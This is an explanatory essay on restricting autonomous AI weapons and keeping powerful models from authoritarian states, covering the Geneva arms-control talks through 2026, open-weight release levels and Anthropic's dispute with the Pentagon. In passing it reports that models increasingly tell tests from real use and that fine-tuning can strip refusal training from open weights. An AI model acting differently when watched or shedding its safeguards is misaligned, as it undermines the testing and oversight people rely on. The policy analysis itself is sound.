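# Restricting AI weapons until they are safe, and keeping powerful AI from authoritarian regimes

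## What the two arguments claim and the terms they use

People who want limits on the military and political uses of artificial intelligence tend to rely on two arguments. The first is that armed forces should not develop or field advanced AI weapons until they can use them safely. The second is that developers should not distribute powerful AI so freely that oppressive states can turn it into weapons or tools of repression. The two arguments often appear together, sometimes in the same document, but they rest on different premises, and evidence for one often does not support the other.

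The weapons in question are mostly autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) use almost the same definition in a joint appeal, which the NE Herald quotes in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. The distribution argument covers a broader range of AI, including the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both civilian and military or harmful purposes.

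### The argument about weapons

1. Present AI systems are too unreliable, or too hard to control, to select and attack targets.
2. Fielding them anyway does harm that is hard to undo.
3. Waiting until they improve costs less than that harm.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asserted the first premise in February 2026. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the department is the former US Department of Defense), he wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, his term for weapons that select and engage targets without any human in the loop. He added that the necessary guardrails do not exist yet. His claim deserves some credence because he was calling his own company's product unfit for a use that a paying customer wanted, though the statement contains no test results.

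Independent evidence also supports this view. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, found that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) fail more often as tasks get longer, and that no known technique yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before deployment less trustworthy. But the report covers general-purpose AI, so a loitering munition that runs narrow image-recognition software would need its own trials.

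The ICRC has a slightly different concern, predictability. In March 2026 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operation. It wants these weapons used only where no civilians are present, under human supervision and with a working means of deactivation. The ban on targeting people would not end once the weapons became safe enough. It would cover even a perfectly accurate anti-personnel weapon, so better engineering could satisfy Amodei without satisfying the ICRC. The idea of a temporary ban dates back to 2013, when a UN rapporteur proposed a moratorium.

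Soldiers with conventional weapons also kill the wrong people, and those deaths are just as permanent, so the premise about harm needs a comparison between AI weapons and conventional ones. Casualty investigations and side-by-side trials could provide it, but they would have to count how many people a single fault can harm before anyone intervenes. The ICRC emphasizes deactivation for this reason.

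The US government openly rejects the premise about waiting. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, sent senior commanders a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which describes military AI as a race. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes its central judgement: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. Hegseth has also described barriers in test and evaluation as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He can therefore accept that the systems are imperfect and still reject the argument.

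In an advocacy paper of August 2026, the ICRC replied, in effect, that early rules save money by giving developers clarity and avoiding costly redesigns. That may well be true, but it addresses manufacturers' costs, while Hegseth is concerned about the danger of facing an enemy who did not wait. Only evidence about what rivals have fielded, and how well it works, could settle that concern.

### The argument about distribution

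1. Oppressive states want the capability.
2. Open release gives it to them sooner or more cheaply.
3. Restriction would delay them.

"Open release" means publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users can access it only through those servers.

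The fullest official statement of the argument is the 2024 *Geopolitical Considerations* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The agency argues that "countries of concern" can take American weights, skip the expense of training, and spend the savings on applications or other technologies. Their engineers can study the design. Their armed forces can run the model on their own machines, even where network connections are poor, for work such as target recognition or controlling drone swarms, without the American developer ever knowing. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to make it harder for rivals to train strong models, but a finished model spares them the training. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) needs far less computing power than the original training, as the Center for Security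 and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explained the same year.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Procurement papers and military research articles can show that a state wants AI for a purpose. Records of a project using a particular model can show that open release was useful to the state. Neither can show that a restriction would cause delay, because an army that builds on one company's open model might otherwise have used another company's, or trained its own a few months later. A restriction delays the army only if such a substitute is missing, worse or late. NTIA acknowledged this uncertainty when it called the marginal risk of open models unknown, meaning the risk they add beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

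The supply of substitutes has also grown since NTIA wrote. In 2024 the worry was about American weights flowing to China. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described Chinese developers as particularly important providers of open-weight models and estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. By that estimate, withholding American weights would delay access to similar capabilities by months, and perhaps not at all where a Chinese open model is already good enough for the job.

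### Where the two arguments collide

A government that accepts the weapons argument develops AI weapons somewhat more slowly. If a rival does not slow down too, the lead that the distribution argument is meant to protect shrinks, and the rival can end up ahead. Amodei's statement reflects both concerns. He refuses to supply fully autonomous weapons now, but he writes that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and he supports export controls on chips so that democracies keep an advantage.

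Whether this problem can be overcome depends on how well the restrictions on distribution work. If they slow the rival, a democracy can wait for safer weapons, but if they fail, waiting becomes more dangerous each month and Hegseth's position gets stronger. Amodei offered to do joint research with the department to make the systems reliable, which would shorten the wait. He says the department did not accept.

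The case for restricting AI weapons can also weaken the case for keeping AI from authoritarian regimes, because if AI is too unreliable for weapons, an oppressive state gains less by obtaining it. CSET notes that the United States, its partners and its adversaries may all find open models too unreliable for military or intelligence work. But armies and police forces do not share one standard of "reliable enough". A government that does not answer to the people it wrongly targets can tolerate a higher error rate, so a model that is unfit for one country's army could still be useful to another country's secret police.

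### From fully closed to fully open

Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), call the choice between open and closed release a false dichotomy. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) provides the standard scheme, which has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, access through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. She saw a trade-off along the whole scale, because keeping a model more closed reduces risk but concentrates power in whoever controls it.

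Bengio and colleagues use a finer version with seven levels. The levels in the table are theirs, as are the examples in every row but the last.

| Level | Example | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed: outsiders cannot use the model | Flamingo (Google) | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Hosted: users go through one application | Midjourney v7 | Log use, filter requests, ban users, fix faults, withdraw the model |
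| API access | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | The same, though another firm's application may stand between developer and end user |
| API access with fine-tuning | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | The same, and screen the data that customers train on |
| Open-weight | DeepSeek R1 | Publish a better version and ask websites to remove copies |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | The same, and take licence-breakers to court |
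| Fully open: weights, data and code without use restrictions | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Publish a better version |

Staged release is a schedule, although Solaiman's scale gives it a separate place. Selected users get the model first and wider groups get it later, while the developer checks for risks or defenders prepare. The process can end in a hosted service or a download, and the developer can stop it at any point before the model is downloaded.

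The most important division for this subject is between the fourth and fifth rows. In the rows above it, the developer can enforce use policies, monitor use and revoke access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls structured access. In the rows below, the developer has permanently lost that power. Bengio and colleagues explain that platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can still take a model down, which hinders casual users, but a motivated user will find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. A provider can repair a hosted model for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish the repair and hope that users adopt it, and products built on the faulty version inherit its faults.

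Anyone with a model's weights can also undo its safeguards. Most models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but further training on harmful examples can reverse this. Developers have begun to make models more resistant to such tampering. According to evidence reviewed by Bengio and colleagues, removing dangerous material from the training data works about ten times better than adding defences later, though the model can lose some useful abilities. In its own tests before release, OpenAI tried adversarial fine-tuning on its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Nobody yet knows how well such measures hold against a determined state.

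There is a good argument for caution in publishing a model's weights, because a developer who withholds them can publish them later but cannot take them back once they are public. Hosting the model and keeping its weights private still leaves risks. Thieves could copy the weights, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers, although they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. A state's hackers can also open an account and use the hosted model. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for cyber operations, and that it could not have done so had the weights been public. This case gives hosting some support because the company could see the abuse and end it, though only after the groups had used the models.

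### Three kinds of oppressive use

A state can use AI for oppression on the battlefield, against its own population, and in cyber operations abroad. Each use requires a different kind of access.

On the battlefield, an authoritarian state needs a model that runs on its own hardware and that a foreign company can't shut off, so this is where open weights are most useful to it. Not all military use by such a state is oppression, so the distribution argument has to be about aggression or unlawful killing. Otherwise it is only a case for keeping rivals weak.

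The state already has cameras, phone records and police files to use against its own population. AI adds the labour needed to combine this information. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that help a government read vast amounts of data could also enable surveillance and social control. Older and cheaper models may be good enough for much of this work, so withholding the newest one may change little.

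Having the strongest model matters more in cyber operations abroad, because the target has defenders, so an attacker may well prefer a hosted model to a weaker open one. NTIA draws a similar inference from the OpenAI case, in which state-linked groups had apparently chosen closed models although open ones existed. Providers also have the best chance of catching attackers who use hosted models.

### Which states count as authoritarian

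An authoritarian regime, as the term is used here, is a government that cannot be removed by free elections and is weakly bound by courts, press or opposition. For actual countries one needs a measure. A widely used one comes from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, sort countries into four types:

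- **Closed autocracy:** no multiparty elections for the executive, and no basic freedoms of expression and association.
- **Electoral autocracy:** multiparty elections take place, but they and the freedoms around them fall short of free and fair.
- **Electoral democracy:** elections are free and fair, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association.
- **Liberal democracy:** all of that, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, with civil liberties and equality before the law.

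The two autocratic types correspond roughly to "authoritarian regime". Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population living in the autocracies. Some countries are so close to the threshold between the two that measurement error could change their classification, so the number of democracies could be anything from 74 to 95.

The list classes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as closed autocracies, and Russia, Iran, India and Ukraine as electoral autocracies. This makes it awkward to turn into policy, because a rule against supplying autocracies would cut off India and also Ukraine, whose partially autonomous weapons Amodei calls "vital to the defense of democracy". In practice, governments restrict their rivals and make exceptions for their partners, and regime type is only part of the reason.

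Being a democracy also doesn't determine how a government will use the tools. Nord and colleagues downgraded the United States from liberal to electoral democracy for 2025, mainly because checks on the presidency had weakened, though its elections remained largely sound. The two uses Amodei refused in February 2026 were fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance by the American government. He pointed out that US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could automatically assemble them into a picture of any person's life, at massive scale.

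## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings by states, asked governments to halt certain work on weapons that choose their own targets until they agreed on rules for such weapons. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called them lethal autonomous robotics. He did not think any army had fielded a fully autonomous one, but some existing systems came close. Israel's Harpy could find and attack radar emitters without further orders. Samsung's guard robots in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas had human operators but also had an "automatic mode".

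Part of Heyns's case was that nobody knows much about a weapon's risks before it exists, and that once it exists, the people who have invested in it will resist controls. Governments in 2013 were saying they had no plans to use such weapons. Heyns pointed out that they had once meant to use aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, but had changed their minds when they saw an advantage in arming them.

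He also doubted that the machines could comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. Its rule of proportionality requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military gain. A robot would have difficulty recognising that a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender. Lawyers explain proportionality with notions like "common sense" and "good faith", which may not translate into a program. If the robot killed someone unlawfully, it was unclear which human should be held responsible. A supervisor with an override button might not help, because robots can decide in nanoseconds.

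Heyns had other reasons that would still apply no matter how much the technology improved. A government that risks none of its own soldiers can go to war more easily, so even if each war killed fewer people, the total could rise. Heyns also feared that states would use the robots to suppress domestic enemies and demonstrations. He took seriously the view that no machine should have the power of life and death over a person, however well it performs. He wanted governments to have time to settle all these issues, which is a broader demand than waiting until the weapons work.

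States debated his report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. It was their first discussion of the subject in an international forum, according to the campaign group Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. No collective pause followed, but later that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject. They have discussed it in Geneva ever since, at informal meetings from 2014 and then in a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

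The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include Russia, Ukraine, China, India and the United States. Moving the discussion to this forum brought in the main military powers but also narrowed the subject. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so the talks largely dropped one of Heyns's fears, that police would use autonomous weapons against their own citizens.

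### Two tiers of rules

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban the worst autonomous weapons and set limits on the rest. Fourteen states, most of them Latin American, had submitted a complete draft of a new CCW protocol by May 2023. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the draft among that year's session papers.

The upper tier consists of the two bans that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the ban on targeting people cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any system whose target profile represents a person.

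The ICRC offers three reasons for banning these weapons outright. It struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not threaten civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers. It expects police and security forces to use them too once they exist, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. And it expects armed groups and criminals to acquire or modify them, as they have with other weapons. The second reason is the most relevant to authoritarian regimes, because a weapon that recognises people and shoots them is at least as useful against a crowd as against an army.

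The ICRC wants autonomous weapons in the regulated tier to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are lawful targets regardless of how they are being used at the time, whereas a bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops. If the soldiers get off before an autonomous weapon reaches the bus, the weapon kills any civilians still on board.

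The draft that the chair circulated in July 2026 omitted both the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objectives by nature. It did forbid weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it made realistic testing, predictability and traceability mandatory. The supporters had therefore lost half of the upper tier before the final bargaining began.

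### How one state can block a mandate

The CCW works by consensus, which in practice means that any party can block a decision by objecting. The rule covers a treaty's text, the mandate to start negotiating one, and even a meeting's agenda. A state that dislikes a future treaty therefore never has to vote against it, because it can object to a word in the mandate or to the list of people allowed in the room.

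Russia and the United States had used this power before. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes an earlier session at which both objected to references to human control and the other states settled for a minimal outcome. CCW parties last placed new limits on a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. A 2003 protocol deals with clearing explosives after a war.

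Defenders of the consensus rule say it keeps the major military powers in the talks, a point India, South Korea and Japan all made in September 2026. The point is fair, because rules that bind only countries without autonomous weapons would achieve little. But a forum that needs every major power to agree will tend to produce whatever the least willing of them can accept.

The talks have moved slowly, as their mandates show. In 2021 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant that the result could be a binding treaty or a non-binding statement of intentions. The United Nations (2025) repeats this wording in its record of the parties'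 later meeting. The experts had until the end of 2026 to finish this work.

### September 2026: agreement on a thinner text

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that had said by August 2026 they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. On the final day, diplomats still doubted there would be any agreement because of US and Russian opposition (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). That evening the group adopted its report by consensus.

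The report contains the first definition of these weapons that all the parties accept, though they call it a "characterization". The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, had described a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood the final wording. According to the United Nations transcript, the characterization depends on what a system can do, and the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. He also distinguished a class of targets from a group that the attacking personnel have picked out themselves. A munition that looks for any tank in an area falls within the characterization, but one sent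 against a particular column of tanks that an officer has identified apparently does not.

The states also agreed that humanitarian law applies, that complying with it requires control and human judgement, and that users must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result" when he reported to the parties the following week, according to the transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

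Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes and the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to exercise human judgement and control, which the ICRC had asked states to keep. Panama's complaint fits the account in RBC-Ukraine's news report *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which says American and Russian delegates edited the text for about 15 hours and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike.

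States agreed on what these weapons are and which existing law applies to them, but agreed on much less about what armies must do differently. Before the text was adopted, Türkiye stated that it creates no new obligations, that control need not be constant or direct, and that even the sentences containing "must" apply only as far as each state's existing commitments go.

### November 2026: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

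In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. A News reports that, by the ICRC's count, 163 states support the call. The committee decides by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but the resolution does not oblige any state to negotiate.

The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Russia disputed the rights of observers on the first day and held up the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) is the most detailed account of what came next, and follows the successive drafts almost hour by hour. Løvold favours a treaty, and the account reflects that.

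Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Some states, including a bloc of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, pushed to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates could explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

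The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take, according to an explainer by A News. The word "elaborate" was also used in 2021, but it referred then to possible measures rather than an instrument, so there has been some progress in five years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty was still open, though any party can still block it in 2028.

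Where each government stood is less obvious than the headlines suggest:

- **Russia** said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. In November its delegates reportedly had no instructions that would let them accept negotiations of any kind.
- **The United States** wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with more sessions and specialist subgroups. It did not commit to a binding treaty. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Americans looked for a compromise in November while the Russians stalled in bad faith, as Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays.
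- **China** asked in September only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In November it was among the states that supported a new protocol or said they were ready to accept one. Iran was too.
- **Ukraine** also supported or was open to a protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, although it is fighting a war in which drones are central.
- **The treaty's supporters** numbered more than 95 at the conference by Stop Killer Robots' count, and more than 100 according to *The Guardian*. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing.

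Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the same relayed reports. France was more flexible in September, however, when it told the other parties that the next mandate could be for negotiations. Regime type does not predict these positions very well, since two autocracies, China and Iran, sounded more open to a treaty than several democracies did.

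### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

Russia and others argue that autonomous weapons need no treaty of their own because humanitarian law already governs every weapon. They are right that the law already applies. An army that sends out a machine unable to tell soldiers from civilians breaks that law, as Heyns agreed.

But the states that rely on this argument have also shown its limits. In September the United States listed matters that the experts had run out of time for, including how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a state should review a system again after modifying it. If the experts still disagree about that after more than a decade, a commander cannot be expected to know the answer. Türkiye reminded the meeting that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains much of the modern law on protecting civilians. "Existing law" therefore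 differs from one army to the next, which is how the patchwork of national interpretations that Austria fears would arise.

A treaty could also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Existing law does not forbid an autonomous weapon merely because it targets people, so clarifying that law would not create a ban. States that oppose a ban therefore have a reason to insist that the law is complete.

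### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Heyns himself set out much of this case. Robots do not take revenge, panic or commit rape. A frightened soldier may shoot at a stranger to be safe, but a robot can approach and fire only if fired upon. It can also keep a digital record of everything it does. Heyns argued that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who set "not always a very high standard", and that if robots ever did better, commanders might have a duty to use them.

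He concluded that the answer depends on the setting. A system that only returns fire might comply with the law on a conventional battlefield but fail when it has to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes. This is a good argument for two tiers over a total ban, because the lower tier allows missile defences and anti-tank weapons, where autonomy is most likely to help.

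The ban on targeting people is harder to defend on these grounds, because it would also outlaw a robot that fires only after being fired on. The ICRC replies that such a robot could not work safely in any realistic battle. That prediction about technology could turn out to be wrong. Amodei's judgement that today's systems are too unreliable supports it for now, but no government has published the comparison with human soldiers that would settle the matter. Anyone who wants a permanent ban needs one of Heyns's other reasons, such as the ease of going to war or the danger to a state's own citizens.

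### Can anyone verify a rule about software?

Inspectors would find it much harder to check whether a drone is autonomous than to count missile silos. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control and one that picks its own targets may have the same airframe, camera, processor and explosive charge. They may differ only in their code, which the owner can replace in minutes after the inspectors leave. Samsung's guard robots already posed this problem in 2013, because their operators could choose whether to run them in an autonomous mode.

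The September characterization depends on what a system can do, so a state can't escape it by declaring that its drone is meant for remote control. But almost any modern drone with a camera may need only one software update to gain that capability. To test for it in advance, inspectors would need the code and perhaps the training data, and Türkiye declared that nothing in the report should require anyone to share either. Few armies would disagree, since an enemy who had the code could look for ways to deceive the weapon.

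Evidence is easier to get after an attack. If a drone completes its strike while its radio link is jammed, it was probably steering itself, although an operator may have chosen the target beforehand. Investigators can also take apart a drone that crashed. The digital trail that Heyns mentions would show whether a human approved a target, if the state holding it handed it over. A News notes that, for now, it is often unclear from public information how far humans took part in a particular attack.

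A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have to work without the kind of inspections used in nuclear agreements. It would depend on soldiers following orders, leaks, captured equipment and honest reporting by states. The voluntary exchanges of national practice that the United States proposed would help a little, mostly among governments that already trust each other. The lack of inspections is a serious weakness, and it is worse for a rule about the degree of human control than for a ban on a recognisable type of weapon.

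### Would authoritarian states ignore a ban?

Weak verification leads to unequal compliance. In a democracy, journalists, courts and legislators can expose a secret programme. An authoritarian regime faces fewer of these checks, so the same treaty might restrain one side more than the other. Russia's conduct in Geneva gives a concrete reason for this worry, which is also part of the race argument that any pause by a democracy helps its rivals.

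How much a law-abiding state would lose depends on what the treaty bans. Under the ICRC's version, it could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, missiles, warships and other drones. It could not use them to target individual people, so it would have to fight infantry with weapons under human control. Ukraine's openness to a protocol suggests that even a country under attack may find such terms tolerable, though its government has not had to accept an actual text.

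The same caution applies to China. As long as Russia is certain to object, any other government can say it is ready for a treaty without risking being bound by one. China's real position will become clear only if someone asks it to accept a specific ban.

A treaty could still affect authoritarian states that refuse to sign. If the treaty bars its members from selling the banned weapons to anyone, a government without its own arms industry would have to find a supplier outside the treaty or do without. That would not stop Russia or China, which can build their own. It might delay smaller regimes that buy their weapons abroad, provided that neither country sells to them.

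### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the CCW parties banned a weapon before any army relied on it. Their protocol forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. At the time, a Chinese company was already offering one for sale and the US Army was developing another. The protocol has no inspection system, but no state has made blinding lasers a normal part of its arsenal.

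The major powers could accept the ban partly because it was narrow. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so armies kept their rangefinders, target designators and other lasers, even those that might blind someone by accident. The major powers also hardly wanted blinding lasers, since soldiers had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy.

Landmines were different because armies had laid them for decades, they were cheap, and they worked. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to write a stronger treaty outside the CCW. Some 14 months later, in December 1997, 122 states signed a total ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa. Russia, China and the United States stayed out. The members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, a process outsiders could observe, and the legal trade almost disappeared. But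 Russia used mines on a huge scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then decided to leave the treaty, citing the Russian threat. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service when the talks took place | Hardly at all | In most armies | In some armies, and spreading |
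| Military value | Low, with easy alternatives | High for a defender | High, especially when an enemy jams radio links |
| What the definition turns on | Purpose of the design | What sets the mine off | What the system is capable of |
| Major powers | Joined | Russia, China and the US stayed out | Russia opposed, US reluctant, China says it is open |
| Checking | None | Destruction of physical stocks | Hard, because the difference lies in software |

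Autonomous weapons in general resemble mines much more than blinding lasers, because they are useful and already in the field. The CCW experts also rejected a definition based on the weapons' purpose, the kind that made the laser protocol easy to accept. Autonomous weapons were closer to the lasers in 2013, when Heyns asked for a pause and no army had yet fielded fully autonomous ones, but much of that advantage has been lost during the years of talks since then.

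The ban on targeting people is narrower, and the mine treaty is a direct model for it. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the ICRC has borrowed almost the same words. In effect, the ICRC asks states to treat a drone that targets people as a mobile mine. States that gave up anti-personnel mines might be willing to give up these drones too, and they would not need Russia's consent if they negotiated outside the CCW.

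Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible place to negotiate a treaty, and the First Committee vote suggests that one could find a majority there. India, South Korea and South Africa have all warned that parallel talks in a second forum could produce conflicting rules and leave out the main producers. States can agree on a treaty in 15 months, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in remarks that RBC-Ukraine relays from *The Guardian*. The harder problem is that a treaty without Russia would be hardest on the countries along its border, which are also the most likely to leave. Finland and the Baltic states faced the same problem with mines.

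## Anthropic's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons

While diplomats in Geneva argued over a treaty, Anthropic tried to limit autonomous weapons by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies began using its AI model, Claude, in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its ordinary customers, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

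At first the Pentagon accepted these terms. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

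On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

### Why Amodei refused each use

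Amodei answered publicly two days later. He objected to fully autonomous weapons only until models were more reliable and had proper guardrails.

Amodei would object to mass domestic surveillance however much the technology improved, because a more accurate model would assemble a more complete picture of each citizen's life. He called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that, where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic also raised a reliability problem privately, warning the Pentagon by email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but fixing that problem would not have changed Amodei's answer.

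Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the two restrictions would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do. But the two sides seem to have meant different things by surveillance. Amodei's main example was the records that agencies can lawfully buy without a warrant, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would let them feed those records into Claude.

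Congress could close this gap by requiring a warrant for bought data, and Amodei notes that buying such data has met opposition from both parties. Until Congress acts, a supplier's terms serve as a substitute for a law, but they bind only that supplier's product. Anthropic's refusal also protects only Americans, because the company supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. That is consistent with a principle about how a democracy should treat its own voters, but it is narrower than a general right to privacy.

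### What "reliable enough" would mean for a weapon

A weapon's error rate means little unless we know where an army will use it. Suppose a drone recognises 99% of enemy tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 100 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, it would attack 99 tanks and one civilian vehicle. On a road with ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same drone would attack about ten of each, so half of its strikes would hit civilians.

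In practice the error rate would probably rise too, because war produces conditions missing from the training data, such as smoke, snow or a tractor under a tarpaulin. The enemy will also try to deceive the machine.

Ruling out rare errors also takes many trials. Testers need about 300 consecutive trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it fails less than once in 10,000. These results apply to combat only if the trials resemble combat conditions.

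A commander also has to know when a weapon is likely to fail, not just how often. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases, all of them at dusk, is safer than one that is wrong in a random 1%, because the commander can ground it at dusk. Unlike soldiers, who make different mistakes, a thousand drones running one model could all make the same mistake within minutes.

Human oversight helps only if the supervisor has the time and information to disagree with the machine. Accountability requires that an investigator can trace a wrongful strike to a person's decision.

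Neither side has published figures that would show how far Claude falls short. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", but Lin's account of the facts contains no error rates for any military task. Amodei also did not specify in his public statement what test result would satisfy him. This is a weakness in a conditional refusal, because a customer cannot work towards an unspecified threshold.

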